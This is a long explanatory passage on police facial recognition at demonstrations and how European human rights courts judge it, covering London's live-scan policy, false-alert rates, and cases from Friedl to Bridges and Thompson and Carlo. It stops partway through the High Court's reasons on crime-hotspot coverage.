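# Human rights rulings and facial recognition at protests: what European courts require and how far they restrain governments

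## How facial recognition works on a crowd and how human rights courts decide

Facial recognition software estimates how similar two pictures of a face are. Police use it to find or identify people by comparing a face from a street camera, a phone or a social media post with pictures they already hold. At a demonstration, this lets officers learn who took part without stopping anyone, and some governments have used it that way against peaceful protesters. In Europe, the main legal limit on the practice is the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. National judges apply it, and so does the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court), which hears complaints against states. The European Union, a separate organisation, has its own rules for its 27 members.

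### A live scan, step by step

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera, in real time, with a watchlist of faces the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police began using it in 2016 and made it fully operational in January 2020. Much of what the public knows about the London system comes from litigation. In the High Court case *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the force's written policy on live scans. Thompson is a community worker whom officers stopped near London Bridge after the system mistook him for his brother. Carlo directs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The two sides agreed on how a scan works but disagreed about the law.

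Before a deployment, officers assemble the watchlist from existing pictures, and the software converts each one into a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents the face. Cameras then film a patch of street that the police call the Zone of Recognition, which is small enough to give usable images. The cameras usually sit on a van, but in Croydon the Metropolitan Police fixed them to lampposts for a six-month pilot that began in October 2025. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives the results.

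When a face enters the zone, the software computes its template and scores its similarity to the templates on the watchlist. The police set a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes the threshold as a value between 0 and 1. The Metropolitan Police used 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. The score is not a probability, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two faces belong to one person. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more people on the watchlist.

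After an alert, specially trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach. Under the London policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or a detention, but officers are generally expected to speak to the person. Thompson's experience suggests that this human check offers limited protection. The officers doubted that he was the man on the list, but they still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

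If a face triggers no alert, the software deletes its template at once and blurs the face on the operator's screen. With some exceptions, the force deletes the footage within 31 days and the watchlist within 24 hours. But the system must check everyone in the area to find a handful of listed people, as critics stress in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026).

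### Searches after the event and checks by phone

Retrospective facial recognition starts from a recording. An investigator takes a still from street cameras, a doorbell, a phone or social media and runs it against a database, and the software lists the most similar faces. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any match to the investigating officer. British forces mostly search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports more than 25,000 such searches a month in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

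Unlike with a live scan, no van or sign warns protesters that police may search footage of them, and the search can happen weeks later. Marchers and bystanders supply much of the footage themselves. The pool of faces is also far bigger than a watchlist because it includes people nobody was looking for on the day. British police identified 127 suspects this way after the riots of August 2024, which followed the killing of children in Southport. Police can also use the method to identify people who did nothing violent. The European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man whom Moscow police traced after pictures of his one-person protest appeared on the messaging service Telegram.

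Handheld checks, which British police call operator-initiated facial recognition, fall between the two. An officer photographs someone with a phone app, which compares the picture with police databases within moments. The Home Office presents this as a way to identify someone without arresting them. South Wales and Gwent police adopted it first. Computer Weekly reported that London followed with a six-month pilot of about 100 devices. By 20 November 2026, a hundred officers had the app on the streets.

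Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that people in Britain generally do not have to identify themselves to the police unless they have broken the law, and that a phone camera removes that choice. The group also found that black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses of the app in South Wales, where they make up 7% of the population. An officer with the app can identify a single marcher at a demonstration without a watchlist or a later search.

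### What a march of 100,000 would produce

A false alert occurs when the system wrongly matches someone to a person on the watchlist. The expected number of false alerts at a march is the number of faces scanned multiplied by the rate of false alerts per face. The London evidence includes several rates that could be used.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's software on footage from real deployments, with the threshold at 0.6. It found one false alert for every 6,000 faces when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and one for every 60,000 when it held 1,000. In live use between 1 January and 10 September 2024, the force had one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the force's later false alert rate as 0.0003% over more than three million faces.

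| Where the rate comes from | False alerts per face | Expected false alerts among 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, watchlist of 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | about 17 |
| Laboratory, watchlist of 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 | about 2 |
| London streets, January to September 2024 | 1 in 33,435 | about 3 |
| London streets, later police figure | 3 in a million | 0.3, or one false alert in about three such marches |

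The spread has two main causes, the length of the watchlist and the threshold. Each face added to the list is another chance of a resemblance, and in the laboratory a list ten times as long gave about ten times as many false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records lists of around 18,500 faces by October 2026, nearly double the longest list in the laboratory figures above. If false alerts kept rising in proportion, a list that size would produce about 31 per 100,000 people at the old threshold. The threshold is now higher, and street results since the change have been much better than the laboratory worst case. From 11 September to the end of 2024 the system generated 453 alerts, none false. From January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person.

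A weakness of these street figures is that the police force compiles them itself. Its records include columns for "unconfirmed" alerts, and an officer who lets somebody walk on may never learn who the person was. Still, only a large number of undetected errors would change the overall picture.

A system with a low error rate per face can also get a high share of its alerts wrong. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). In London's 2024 street figures, by contrast, 2.1% of alerts were false. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the later Metropolitan Police figure were black, though the force said the sample was too small for the imbalance to be statistically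 significant.

A large march would probably produce between zero and a couple of dozen false alerts. A false alert can mean a frightening stop for the person concerned, but correct identifications matter at least as much for the right to protest. If 2.1% of alerts were false, three false alerts would imply roughly 140 alerts in total, nearly all correct. That assumes marchers appear on watchlists as often as the people police scanned in 2024, which may well overestimate how many marchers are listed.

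The one real observation so far comes from 16 May 2026, when the Metropolitan Police scanned people near an anti-immigration march, a first for a London protest according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). London Loves Business' *Met to use facial recognition at Robinson rally but not pro-Palestine march* reported a senior officer's statement that the cameras would be in Camden, in an area marchers were likely to use, and not along the route or at the rally points. At King's Cross the system scanned an estimated 13,111 faces, compared them with a list of 17,314 and produced three alerts, which led to three arrests. The same rate over 100,000 faces would give about 23 alerts. The force recorded no false alerts that day, but it also recorded zero confirmed true alerts, presumably by mistake.

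Whether correct identification threatens protest depends on whose faces are in the database. London's policy allows it to include people such as suspects, those wanted by the courts and those under certain court orders. A government could use the same equipment with a list of protest organisers, and better accuracy would make it more effective at identifying them. The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, in a 2020 report that the Strasbourg judges quoted in *Glukhin*, observed that assemblies had traditionally given participants some protection against being singled out. Software that recognises everybody correctly removes that protection. The legal argument is therefore less about error rates than about who may be identified, for what reason and under what rules.

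### Three rights and four questions

Courts mainly apply three articles of the Convention in these cases. Article 8 protects everyone's right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to hold opinions and share information and ideas without interference by public authorities. Article 11 protects peaceful assembly and association with others. Scanning a crowd raises an issue under Article 8 because the software extracts data about each person's body. It can also raise issues under Articles 10 and 11 when the crowd has gathered to express a view, or when police use the result to punish someone for expressing one.

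The state can limit all three rights. The second paragraph of each article sets the conditions, and judges check them in a fixed order.

1. Is there an interference, meaning a state act that touches the right and so has to be justified? In 2019 English judges held that a live scan interferes with the private life of everyone it reads, even if deletion follows almost immediately, because the software extracts data unique to that person. The Metropolitan Police now instructs its officers to work on the same assumption.
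2. Is the interference "in accordance with the law", or, in the wording of Articles 10 and 11, "prescribed by law"? Some rule of national law has to permit it. The rules also need what lawyers call quality of law: they must be public, foreseeable in their effect and a protection against arbitrary use.
3. Does it pursue a legitimate aim? Each article has a list. All three lists include national security, public safety and the prevention of disorder or crime, so governments seldom fail here.
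4. Is it necessary in a democratic society? The interference must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. Here judges weigh the seriousness of the offence, the intrusiveness of the method and the number of bystanders it affects.

The order matters because if the rules fail the second question, the state has violated the Convention and the judges need not weigh benefits against harms. The High Court stressed that the two inquiries are separate, since a power can have clear rules and still be disproportionate in a given case. Thompson and Carlo argued only the second question, and accepted that live facial recognition is not unlawful in every circumstance. If a claimant wins on the second question, the police may be able to write better rules and carry on. Only the fourth question tests whether police should have scanned those people, on that occasion, for that purpose.

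### Who decides, and who checks that states obey

A complaint begins in the national courts. In the United Kingdom, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets judges apply the Convention directly, so the High Court could hear a Convention challenge to a London police policy. The Strasbourg Court takes a case only after the person has used the effective remedies available at home. This rule, called exhaustion of domestic remedies, gives the state a chance to correct its own mistake. The application must arrive within four months of the final national decision. A London claimant would ordinarily have to go from the High Court to the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court before applying to Strasbourg.

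A Chamber of seven judges hears most Strasbourg cases that raise a new point, but it can hand a difficult case directly to the Grand Chamber of seventeen, whose judgments carry the most authority in later cases. After a Chamber judgment, either side has three months to ask for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, and a panel of five judges accepts only exceptional requests. If neither side asks, the judgment becomes final when the three months end. The Chamber judgment in *Glukhin*, delivered on 4 July 2023, became final on 4 October.

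In answering the fourth question, the Strasbourg judges leave states some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation, because national authorities know local conditions better and answer to local voters. The margin is wider where European countries disagree or where national security is at stake, and narrower where a measure intrudes on an intimate part of private life or restricts political speech. It is hard to predict how much room the judges will allow for police surveillance of a demonstration, since the government can point to public order and protesters can point to the political nature of the event. National judges have their own reasons for restraint. The High Court noted that Parliament and the police choose policing policy, and that judges decide only whether the choice is lawful.

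A Strasbourg judgment binds the state that lost. The judges can declare a violation and award compensation, but they cannot strike down a statute or quash a police policy. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, who usually act through diplomats, supervises compliance. The losing government reports to the Committee what it has paid and what it plans to change, and the Committee keeps the case open until it is satisfied. If a state refuses to comply, the Committee can send the matter back to the Court, but the system ultimately relies on pressure from other governments.

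The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg is a separate institution that interprets European Union law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights and legislation on police data. People cannot normally take their own government there. Instead, a national judge who is unsure what EU law requires pauses the case and asks the court. Every court in the Union must follow the answer, even if that means refusing to apply a conflicting national statute. The European Commission can also sue a member state there, and the court can fine a state that ignores a ruling. Protesters in Paris or Berlin can therefore rely on both EU law and the Convention, while those in London can rely on the Convention but have no route to the EU court because the United Kingdom has left the Union.

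## When watching a demonstration interferes with private life

If the police have not interfered with anyone's private life, the claim fails, and the government need not show that it had clear rules or a good reason. There is an obvious argument that watching a demonstration does not interfere with private life. People who march through a city with banners want others to see them, so it is hard to say what privacy they lose when a police officer sees them too.

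In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights drew on several decades of cases to explain that private life includes forming relationships with other people, much of which happens in public. A person's reasonable expectation of privacy is relevant but not conclusive, and somebody who knowingly joins an event that others will film can expect less. The court also attaches importance to the face because it distinguishes its owner from everyone else. People therefore have a right to control pictures of their face, which includes objecting when someone records, keeps or copies one.

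Whether watching a demonstration interferes with private life therefore depends mostly on what the state does with what it sees. Police do not interfere with anyone's private life merely by watching a street through a camera that stores nothing. They can interfere with it once they make a systematic or permanent record, particularly of someone they have identified. Unlike a passer-by who briefly saw the march, an official with a record can look up a marcher years later and combine the picture with other information.

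### Photographs at a Vienna sit-in

In February 1988 Ludwig Friedl helped to organise a round-the-clock sit-in about homelessness in an underground passage near the Vienna opera. About fifty people took part. The authorities photographed the scene on 17 February, partly to document the sanitary conditions. At about one in the morning on 19 February, police told everyone to leave because the sit-in obstructed pedestrians and had no permit. They recorded the identities of 57 people, filmed the operation and took more photographs in case of prosecutions. Austria later decided not to prosecute because the offences were trivial.

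Friedl complained to Strasbourg. Until 1998 a separate body, the European Commission of Human Rights (unrelated to the EU's Commission), examined complaints first and gave an opinion on them. In *Friedl v. Austria* (1994), the Commission found that the police had interfered with Friedl's private life by questioning him to establish his identity and recording his answers, but that this was justified. It found no interference in their photographing him and keeping the pictures.

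The Commission gave several reasons for its finding on the photographs. Nobody had entered Friedl's home, the pictures showed a public event that he had chosen to join, and the police had taken them only to document the state of the passage and the conduct of people they might prosecute. The Commission also gave weight to the Austrian government's assurances that officers had noted no names with the photographs, had not entered the pictures or personal details into a data processing system, and had not used data processing to identify anyone.

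The Commission did not rank its reasons, so it is hard to say how much weight it gave the assurances, though they seem to have mattered a good deal. Austria kept the photographs in its administrative files on the sit-in, and the police had recorded Friedl's personal details the same night, so his face was anonymous in those files only because nobody had matched it to his name.

The members agreed unanimously that Austria had not violated Article 8, but only by 14 votes to 9 that it did not have to give Friedl a way to complain there about the photographs. The nine thought his claim was at least arguable. Danelius, who voted with the majority, wrote that taking a picture in a public place was in most circumstances a trivial act that others had to tolerate.

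The European Court of Human Rights did not rule on these questions in *Case of Friedl v. Austria* (1995) because the parties settled. Austria paid 148,787.60 schillings, about two thirds of it for legal costs, and agreed to destroy the photographs and negatives. The finding that police photographs of a protest do not interfere with private life therefore rests on the Commission's opinion alone.

One of the Commission's tests was whether the authorities meant the pictures for limited use or were likely to make them available to the general public. In *Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the Strasbourg Court found an interference where street-camera footage of a man in a public place went to the media. Someone who accepts being seen by the few people passing in a street has not accepted being seen on television. The same reasoning would presumably apply to police who publish stills of marchers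 and ask the public for names.

### Records that police keep and can search

Storing information about a person's private life interferes with it, even if the information is never used or disclosed. The Strasbourg Court applied this rule in *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), a case about files held by the Swedish security police. The rule covers records of what people do in public, and the Court has applied it to Romanian files on people who took part in anti-government demonstrations.

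*S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) concerned fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles taken from people suspected but not convicted of offences. Since 2001 the law had let police keep this material indefinitely, whatever the suspect's age, if the alleged offence could lead to prison. The Grand Chamber found that keeping it interfered with private life and that such a blanket power was disproportionate. Two parts of the reasoning matter for pictures of protesters. The judges said that whether a record touches private life depends on its context, its nature, how the authorities use and process it, and what results they could obtain from it. They also held that a DNA profile's ability to reveal family relationships was enough for an interference, however rarely the police searched for relatives.

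Both points arose again in the European Court of Human Rights' *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020). In 2008, police stopped Fergus Gaughran at a checkpoint in Northern Ireland, arrested him for drink-driving, and took his fingerprints, a DNA sample and a photograph. He pleaded guilty, and the court fined him £50 and banned him from driving for a year. The police intended to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely.

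The UK Supreme Court had accepted this in 2015, noting that the photograph was on a standalone database that could not match faces. Once the case reached Strasbourg, the government confirmed that officers could upload pictures from the local system to the Police National Database, which did have facial recognition software. The Strasbourg judges called the status of police photographs a somewhat novel question for them, since the old Commission had repeatedly found that keeping such pictures did not interfere with private life. They listed *Friedl* among those decisions, although they described the group as cases about photographs taken on arrest and the pictures in *Friedl* were taken at a sit-in in Vienna.

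The judges had no doubt that there was an interference with Gaughran's private life. Police had taken his picture on arrest, would hold it indefinitely and might apply facial recognition to it. The judges did not need evidence that anyone had ever searched for his face. They found a violation because the police kept the data without regard to the seriousness of the offence or any continuing need, and Gaughran had no real way to have the decision reviewed. The government had argued that more data prevents more crime. The judges replied that, in a scheme with no time limit, this argument would justify storing information on the entire population.

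*Gaughran* matters for protest because it shifts attention from what police have done with a picture to what they can do with it. It has limits as a precedent because the police knew who Gaughran was and had a criminal conviction to link to his photograph, whereas a picture of a crowd may contain thousands of unidentified people.

### John Catt and the extremism database

The leading case on protesters' records involved very little technology. John Catt, born in 1925, had attended peace demonstrations since 1948. In 2005 he began going to protests by Smash EDO, a campaign to close a Brighton factory that made weapons and weapon components. Some of these protests involved serious disorder. Police arrested Catt twice for obstructing the highway, but no court convicted him of an offence.

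In 2010 he asked the police what information they held on him and received 66 entries from the Extremism Database. Most concerned Smash EDO, but thirteen covered other events, including a trade union conference, a demonstration at the Labour Party conference and a protest about Gaza. Most entries gave his name, date of birth and address and recorded that he had attended. Some described his appearance, and the police also disclosed a photograph of him at a demonstration in 2007. When he asked them to delete the entries, they refused without giving reasons.

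The British courts disagreed. The High Court thought Article 8 did not apply. The Court of Appeal found an unjustified interference, and remarked that the police had not claimed that the information on Catt had ever helped them. The UK Supreme Court then ruled for the police by four votes to one in *R (Catt) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2015).

All five Supreme Court judges accepted that keeping the records was an interference. Lord Sumption, who gave the main opinion, considered it minor because the police had used no intrusive methods and the information was not intimate or sensitive, since it concerned the public acts of people who wanted to draw attention to a cause. He also argued that police cannot tell which intelligence will be useful until they can fit it into a pattern. The records could help them assess the risk of disorder, find witnesses and study how groups linked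 to violence were organised. Ruck Keene (2015), in *R (Catt) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, notes that police kept information on participants in a long-running campaign marked by repeated crime even if those people had committed no offence.

Lady Hale joined the majority for a narrower reason. The police had no file on Catt himself, and his details appeared only in reports about events and in records on other people. She thought a dossier that gathered everything about him would have needed particular justification. Facial recognition weakens that distinction, because officers who can search stored pictures by face can assemble a person's history of protest without opening a file on them. Lord Toulson, dissenting, could not see what the police gained from an indefinite record of a man peacefully exercising a democratic right.

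In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8. They considered the collection of the information separately from its retention. Collecting it was justified, because police had good reason to monitor Smash EDO and Catt had repeatedly and publicly aligned himself with a violent group. Under this reasoning, a peaceful person can end up in police records because of who else is at the march.

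The judges took a different view of keeping the information. There was no maximum period, and the only certainty was that police would hold the data for at least six years before a review. The judges saw no sign of meaningful reviews in Catt's case. His right to ask for deletion had achieved little, and the government had discovered four further records only after the Supreme Court had ruled. The police themselves had concluded that he was not a danger to anyone. The government argued that finding and deleting the entries would be too much work, but the judges answered that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as a reason not to delete entries.

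The court thus found a violation on the fourth question, necessity. The judges expressed concern about the vague legal basis for the database but left the second question undecided. Two of them, Koskelo and Felici, wrote separately that the court should have decided the case on that question.

European data protection rules give special protection to data "revealing" political opinions, even if the data doesn't state the opinion. Catt's records qualified because, unlike a name and address alone, a name on a list of people at a Gaza protest or a trade union conference shows something about that person's politics. Lord Sumption had judged the information by how public and how intimate it was, and by that measure it was harmless. The Strasbourg judges normally defer to national judges who have weighed both sides carefully, but they did not defer to the Supreme Court here, partly because they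 considered the sensitivity of political data central to the case. They also noted that the police definition of extremism covered criminal acts outside the democratic process, while some of the events on Catt's record were plainly part of that process.

A facial recognition match at a march produces two kinds of data from EU law's list of specially protected data. The template is biometric data used to identify a person, and the place where police captured it can reveal a political opinion.

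### Four hard cases

The decided cases leave some awkward situations, and the answer often depends on small differences in what the police do.

Under the rule the Strasbourg Court repeated in *Glukhin*, watching a march through a camera that records nothing is not in itself an interference with private life. This would apparently hold even if an officer recognised activists on the screen, until somebody wrote down their names. The rule does not cover live facial recognition, because the software measures each face and compares it with a list. The London system also stores its ordinary footage for a time, so it would not qualify as a camera that records nothing.

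It is harder to say whether police interfere with private life when they keep a crowd photograph but never search it. *Friedl* suggests they do not, and the English judges who ruled on live scans in 2019 accepted that merely photographing someone in a public place is not an interference. But the photograph is a permanent record, and people have a right to object to the keeping of their image. Under *Gaughran*, the possibility of a facial search also counts, even if no search takes place. The answer probably depends on how police store the photograph. If they photograph a march to plan stewarding at the next one and delete the pictures within days, it is difficult to see an interference. If they keep the pictures indefinitely on a system with a facial search function, the case is much closer to *Gaughran*, although they have not yet identified anyone in them.

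If officers run the same photograph through facial recognition five years later, they clearly interfere with private life, because they identify a previously anonymous person at a political event. Under Council of Europe guidelines from 2021, which the judges quoted in *Glukhin*, an image becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. The guidelines also call for a specific legal basis before authorities extract templates from pictures that they or others took for a different purpose, even if the pictures were posted online. On this view, a power to photograph a march for public order reasons would not be enough to allow officers to search the faces in it afterwards. If the software extracts a template from every face in the frame, the reasoning of the English courts on live scans suggests that it affects everyone in the picture,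 including people the officers were not looking for.

In 2019, English judges treated a live facial recognition scan as an interference with private life even though the software deleted the facial template within a second. Edward Bridges had challenged two scans by South Wales Police, one on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and the other at an arms fair three months later. The force denied any interference, arguing that nobody could prove the cameras had captured him, that people in public places expect to be filmed, and that the system discarded his data almost instantly without any human seeing it. The judges found it enough that he had been close to the cameras, and they answered the other arguments by saying that a live scan went well beyond taking a photograph.

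The High Court judgment of April 2026 shows how little such an interference may weigh later on. The judges relied on the Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *Bridges*, which placed live facial recognition between police photographs and intelligence notes such as Catt's, at the less intrusive end, and the fingerprints and DNA in *S. and Marper*, at the other. The technique is new and automated, and it processes sensitive data about large numbers of people of no interest to the police, but it involves nothing like taking a DNA sample. The Court of Appeal also called the effect negligible for someone who is not on the watchlist and whom officers do not stop, and said that it does not become weightier because many other people are in the same position.

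By contrast, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in guidelines of April 2023 that processing biometric data is always a serious interference, even if the police delete the template immediately after a search that finds no match. Both sides agree that there is an interference but disagree about almost everything that follows from it. The English approach matches most people's experience, since someone who walks past the van and hears nothing more has suffered no obvious harm. Its weakness is that it treats scanning an entire march as no more serious, for marchers who are not on the watchlist, than scanning one shopper.

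### Would *Friedl* come out the same way now?

A few photographs of a public sit-in, taken to document an offence and kept out of any system that could identify people, would still be a weak basis for a complaint. The Strasbourg Court continues to take into account that people knowingly join events that others may record. In *Gaughran* it based its result on how the police could now use the picture, and did not declare the Commission's old decisions wrong.

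Those facts would be unusual today. Austria could promise in 1994 that nobody had entered the Vienna photographs into a data processing system because police could still keep pictures as prints and negatives in an office file. Police photographs are now digital, so to give the same assurance a government would have to show that facial recognition could not be used to search them, now or later. Such assurances can quickly go out of date. In *Gaughran*, the UK Supreme Court relied on one in 2015 that by 2020 no longer described what the police could do.

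The argument that Friedl had voluntarily joined a public event is also weaker. Catt had done the same dozens of times, and the Strasbourg judges treated his attendance as information that deserved more protection because it was political. If Friedl's photographs were on a searchable police system, the Court would probably find an interference.

Austria could still try to justify the interference. Its files were due to be destroyed in 2001, ten years after their last use, which is better than the open-ended system in *Catt*. The Court would probably accept the taking of the photographs, as it accepted the collection of Catt's data. Keeping them for another decade after the authorities had decided that the offences were too trivial to prosecute would be much harder to defend. The Commission accepted the retention of Friedl's written personal details partly because the interference was slight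 and the details were not stored on a computer, which is rarely true of police records now.

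## What the law must say before police may scan faces

When police interfere with someone's private life, they must act "in accordance with the law". The national law that permits the interference need not be a statute. In England, police have a general duty under the common law (law built up by judges case by case) to prevent and detect crime, and the courts accept this as a sufficient basis for live facial recognition.

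The rules on using the power must also have quality of law, which means that people can read them and foresee how officers will apply them, and that they protect people against arbitrary decisions. The Metropolitan Police publishes its policy on live scans, and nobody disputes that it is readable, so the argument in London has been about the other two requirements.

### Phone taps, secret files and a search near an arms fair

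The Strasbourg Court developed this requirement largely in cases about secret surveillance. In *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods learned that police had tapped his telephone. The Court accepted that the law need not let a suspect predict when police will listen, since he could then change his behaviour. But the law must adequately indicate to citizens the circumstances and conditions in which police may use the power, and the Court found English law on phone tapping too obscure to do so.

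*Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) concerned a secret file that the intelligence service held on a man's personal life. Romanian law set no limits on what kinds of information the service could record, whom it could watch, in what circumstances, by what procedure or for how long it could keep the results. It also provided no supervision. It is useful to check the law behind any police database for the same gaps.

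The case closest to protest is *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010). In September 2003 police searched Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to demonstrate against an arms fair in London's Docklands, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist there to film the protest. A counter-terrorism law let officers search anyone in an authorised area without suspecting them of anything. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the power. In that ruling, Lord Bingham described arbitrariness as officials acting on "personal whim, caprice, malice, predilection" or for an improper purpose.

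The Strasbourg judges disagreed about the result. Official guidance told officers how to carry out a search but gave them no criteria for choosing whom to stop, so officers chose on a hunch. In 2026 the High Court contrasted this with *Roberts* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for weapons without suspecting the individual. Whoever authorised those searches needed evidence for a reasonable belief that they were necessary, had to limit the area and the period, and had to record the grounds in writing. Police may therefore search people they do not suspect if rules govern the decision.

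A live scan also affects people whom nobody suspects, but officers don't choose whom to scan, because the camera captures every passer-by. The decisions that matter are whose faces go on the watchlist and where the police put the camera.

### Clear rules can still be unjustified

If a statute ordered police to scan everyone at every demonstration and keep the results for ten years, people could foresee what would happen and officers could not act on a whim, but the scheme would almost certainly be disproportionate. A policy that let any officer scan any crowd at will would lack quality of law even if officers used it sensibly.

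Lord Sumption distinguished legality from proportionality in *Gallagher* (2019), a UK Supreme Court case about disclosing old criminal records. A measure fails the legality test if its scope depends "in practice" on the will of those who apply it. Whether a properly defined power goes too far is a question of proportionality. English judges separate the two tests more strictly than the Strasbourg Court, which often examines clarity and necessity together in surveillance cases.

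The two inquiries still affect each other, because English courts accept that more intrusive measures need more precise rules. If judges regard live facial recognition as only moderately intrusive, they will accept looser rules for it.

### The gaps in the South Wales rules

South Wales Police had probably scanned Edward Bridges's face on a Cardiff street and at an arms fair. He challenged the force's use of facial recognition and lost in the High Court in 2019, where the judges found that the Data Protection Act 2018, a government code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies together provided a sufficient legal basis. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020 because those documents left individual officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

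The first question was who could go on a watchlist. The court found the force's categories of suspects, people wanted on a warrant and vulnerable people clear enough, but the force could also list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The second question was where officers could use the cameras, and none of the documents gave criteria for this. Data protection law required a deployment to be necessary for law enforcement, but that was not enough. Under these rules, an officer who wanted to know more about a protest organiser could arguably have listed that person and used the cameras at the next march.

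The court considered it a crucial safeguard that data on people who match nobody on the list be deleted automatically and almost instantly, and said a policy should spell this out. Otherwise it let the police write their own rules, which could be local and did not need an Act of Parliament. Bridges's lawyers had wanted police to have a reasonable suspicion, or see a real probability, that the people they sought would be at the location. They had also wanted to limit scans to places such as airports and large public gatherings, and watchlists to serious criminals at large. The court considered none of these limits necessary, so a force could comply by adopting criteria that were not particularly strict.

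Bridges also won on two other grounds. The force's data protection impact assessment, which the law requires before risky uses of personal data, was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the scans did not infringe privacy rights. The force had also failed in its equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, because it had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased. The judges did not find that the software was biased. Bridges lost his claim that the scans were disproportionate.

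### The three uses in London's policy

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo sued the police in May 2024. The police then rewrote their policy, and by the hearing in January 2026 only the version of 11 September 2024 was at issue. Thompson, then 39, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. Police were looking for his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Carlo often attends and organises protests and said she avoids events where police use facial recognition cameras. The police accepted that both could bring a Convention claim.

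The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, which the police call use cases. A deployment outside them is forbidden.

| Permitted use | When it applies | Who may go on the watchlist | Where cameras may stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crime hotspot | A small area ranks in the worst quarter of its police command area for crime or for rising crime | Suspects in the types of offence approved for that hotspot; suspects in serious crime; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; high-risk offenders under supervision | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres |
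| B: protective security operation | Police are protecting critical infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence indicates a likely threat to public safety | People with terrorism or national security convictions or cautions; suspects in offences that threaten public safety or in serious crime; people wanted by the courts; people under certain court orders; high-risk offenders under supervision; people sought for counter-terrorism examination | At the site or event, within about 300 metres of it, or near its closest transport access points |
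| C: specific intelligence | Police have intelligence that an eligible person is likely to be at a place | Suspects in serious crime; people wanted by the courts; high-risk offenders under supervision; missing or vulnerable people; victims of serious crime | That place |

Under Use A, police may also scan faces in areas where missing people are likely to be, checking them against a list of everyone the force has recorded as missing. Every deployment requires a written application approved by an authorising officer, who must refuse it if the deployment would be disproportionate. The force must normally announce the deployment in advance and put up signs.

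To identify crime hotspots, the police divide the map of London into a grid of hexagons, each with 200-metre sides and an area of about ten hectares. Analysts score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred. They also factor in the scores of neighbouring hexagons, so that a crime just across a boundary still counts. The grid has been fixed since September 2024, so officers cannot move a boundary to take in a particular street.

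A hexagon has to be in the top quarter only within its own command area, so even the safest part of London will always have hotspots. The policy also lets officers use police intelligence or "operational experience" to assess whether an area belongs in that quarter.

### Does 85% of London qualify?

The claimants argued that these criteria excluded so little that police could scan almost any crowded place. They relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London who mainly studies health care. Using public data and square areas instead of hexagons, he estimated that 85% of the Metropolitan Police's territory could qualify, 47% as crime hotspots and another 38% as access routes close to them.

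Lindsey Chiswick, the police director who answered for the force, objected that this included the Thames, back gardens and private buildings, where police could not put a camera. By the force's analysis, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the usable public space within them covered only 7.6%. Utley then counted only roads, tracks, paths and roadsides, and put 52% of them in hotspots and another 10% on access routes, 62% in all.

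The policy's wording may explain part of the gap between the police's figures and Utley's. An area can qualify by being in the top quarter for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. If few areas are in both top quarters, almost half of London qualifies, which is close to Utley's first figure. The police figure of 25% seems to be based on only one ranking. The police's 7.6% and Utley's 62% also appear to measure different things. The police divided the usable space in hotspots by the whole of London, including land where nobody could be scanned, whereas Utley's figure concerned the roads. Utley's approach is more informative for someone who wants to know whether police could scan them on a typical street, though he could not see the force's internal crime scores, so his figure is an estimate.

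The High Court did not decide who was right and refused to admit Utley's reports. The judges gave four main reasons:

- He had studied only one part of the rules, the location of hotspots, and left out the limits on purpose, watchlists and proportionality.
- The share of London that a policy covers does not show whether it is lawful. The percentage followed from the force's decision to use the worst quarter and not, say, the worst tenth, and the claimants had not challenged that decision.
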